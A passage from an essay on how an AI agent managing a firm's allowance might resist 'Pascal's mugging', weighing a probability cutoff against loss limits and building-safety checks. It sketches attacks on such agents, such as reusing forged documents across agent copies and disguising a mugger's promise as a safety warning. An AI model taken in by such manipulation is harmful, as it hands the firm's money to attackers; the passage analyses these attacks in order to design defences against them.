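The firm's allowance does not make attacks unprofitable. A forger who spends $200 on documents loses money if he can use them only once, for $50. If he sends the same documents to every copy of the agent, he can collect the whole $10,000 allowance. The copies could share a record of their payments and refuse any similar offer until the earlier stranger has kept his promise. The forger would then need a new story, and perhaps new documents, for every $50. This comes close to a limit set from attacker cost, but it works only as long as the agents recognize a reused story. It also assumes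 that attackers care about profit, and Bernstein's warning about the "attacker economist" applies here. Somebody might spend $40,000 on 200 sets of forgeries just to use up the allowance and keep honest strangers from getting any of it.

### What the cutoff still adds

A cutoff is still useful even when the agent judges evidence well and the firm limits its losses. Without one, the yearly allowance would go to whoever promised the largest payoff. With θ at 10^-9, the agent gives nothing to a stranger who offers only their word, which leaves the allowance for offers backed by some evidence. But the firm can lose at most $10,000 a year, so the cutoff can't save it more than that.

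The price of the cutoff depends on what else the agent decides. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk of a building collapse at around one per million buildings per year, or lower, and credits this to many separate efforts in design, construction and maintenance. Each effort may change the risk only slightly. Suppose a $1 check on a building with 1,000 occupants reduces the yearly chance of a fatal collapse by 5 × 10^-10. If everyone inside would die and the firm values a life at $10 million, the check is worth

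5 × 10^-10 × 1,000 × $10 million = $5

An agent that applied θ = 10^-9 to the change in risk would treat the check as worthless and skip it. If it managed a million buildings, it would save $1 million a year on checks and give up $5 million worth of safety. The net loss of $4 million is 400 times the most the cutoff could save it from losing to muggers.

Razdan replies to this kind of objection that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a breakdown of the agent's reasoning, and that specialized safety analyses can use different thresholds for the rest. But a single precaution may have only a tiny effect on even the more likely risks. Separate analyses do help if something reliably sends each decision to the right one, but an attacker would have a reason to present his promise as a safety warning.

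The firm could apply the cutoff only to claims that rest on the word of someone who gains if the agent believes them. The cutoff would then block most muggings without affecting the building checks or the asteroid risk. It would still make the agent ignore some genuine warnings, such as one from a security researcher who has found a serious flaw and asks for a reward. A person could review such claims, or the agent could ask for evidence that it can test itself. With the cutoff restricted in this way and the yearly loss already limited, the exact value of θ would matter much less than how the limits are designed and how the evidence is judged.
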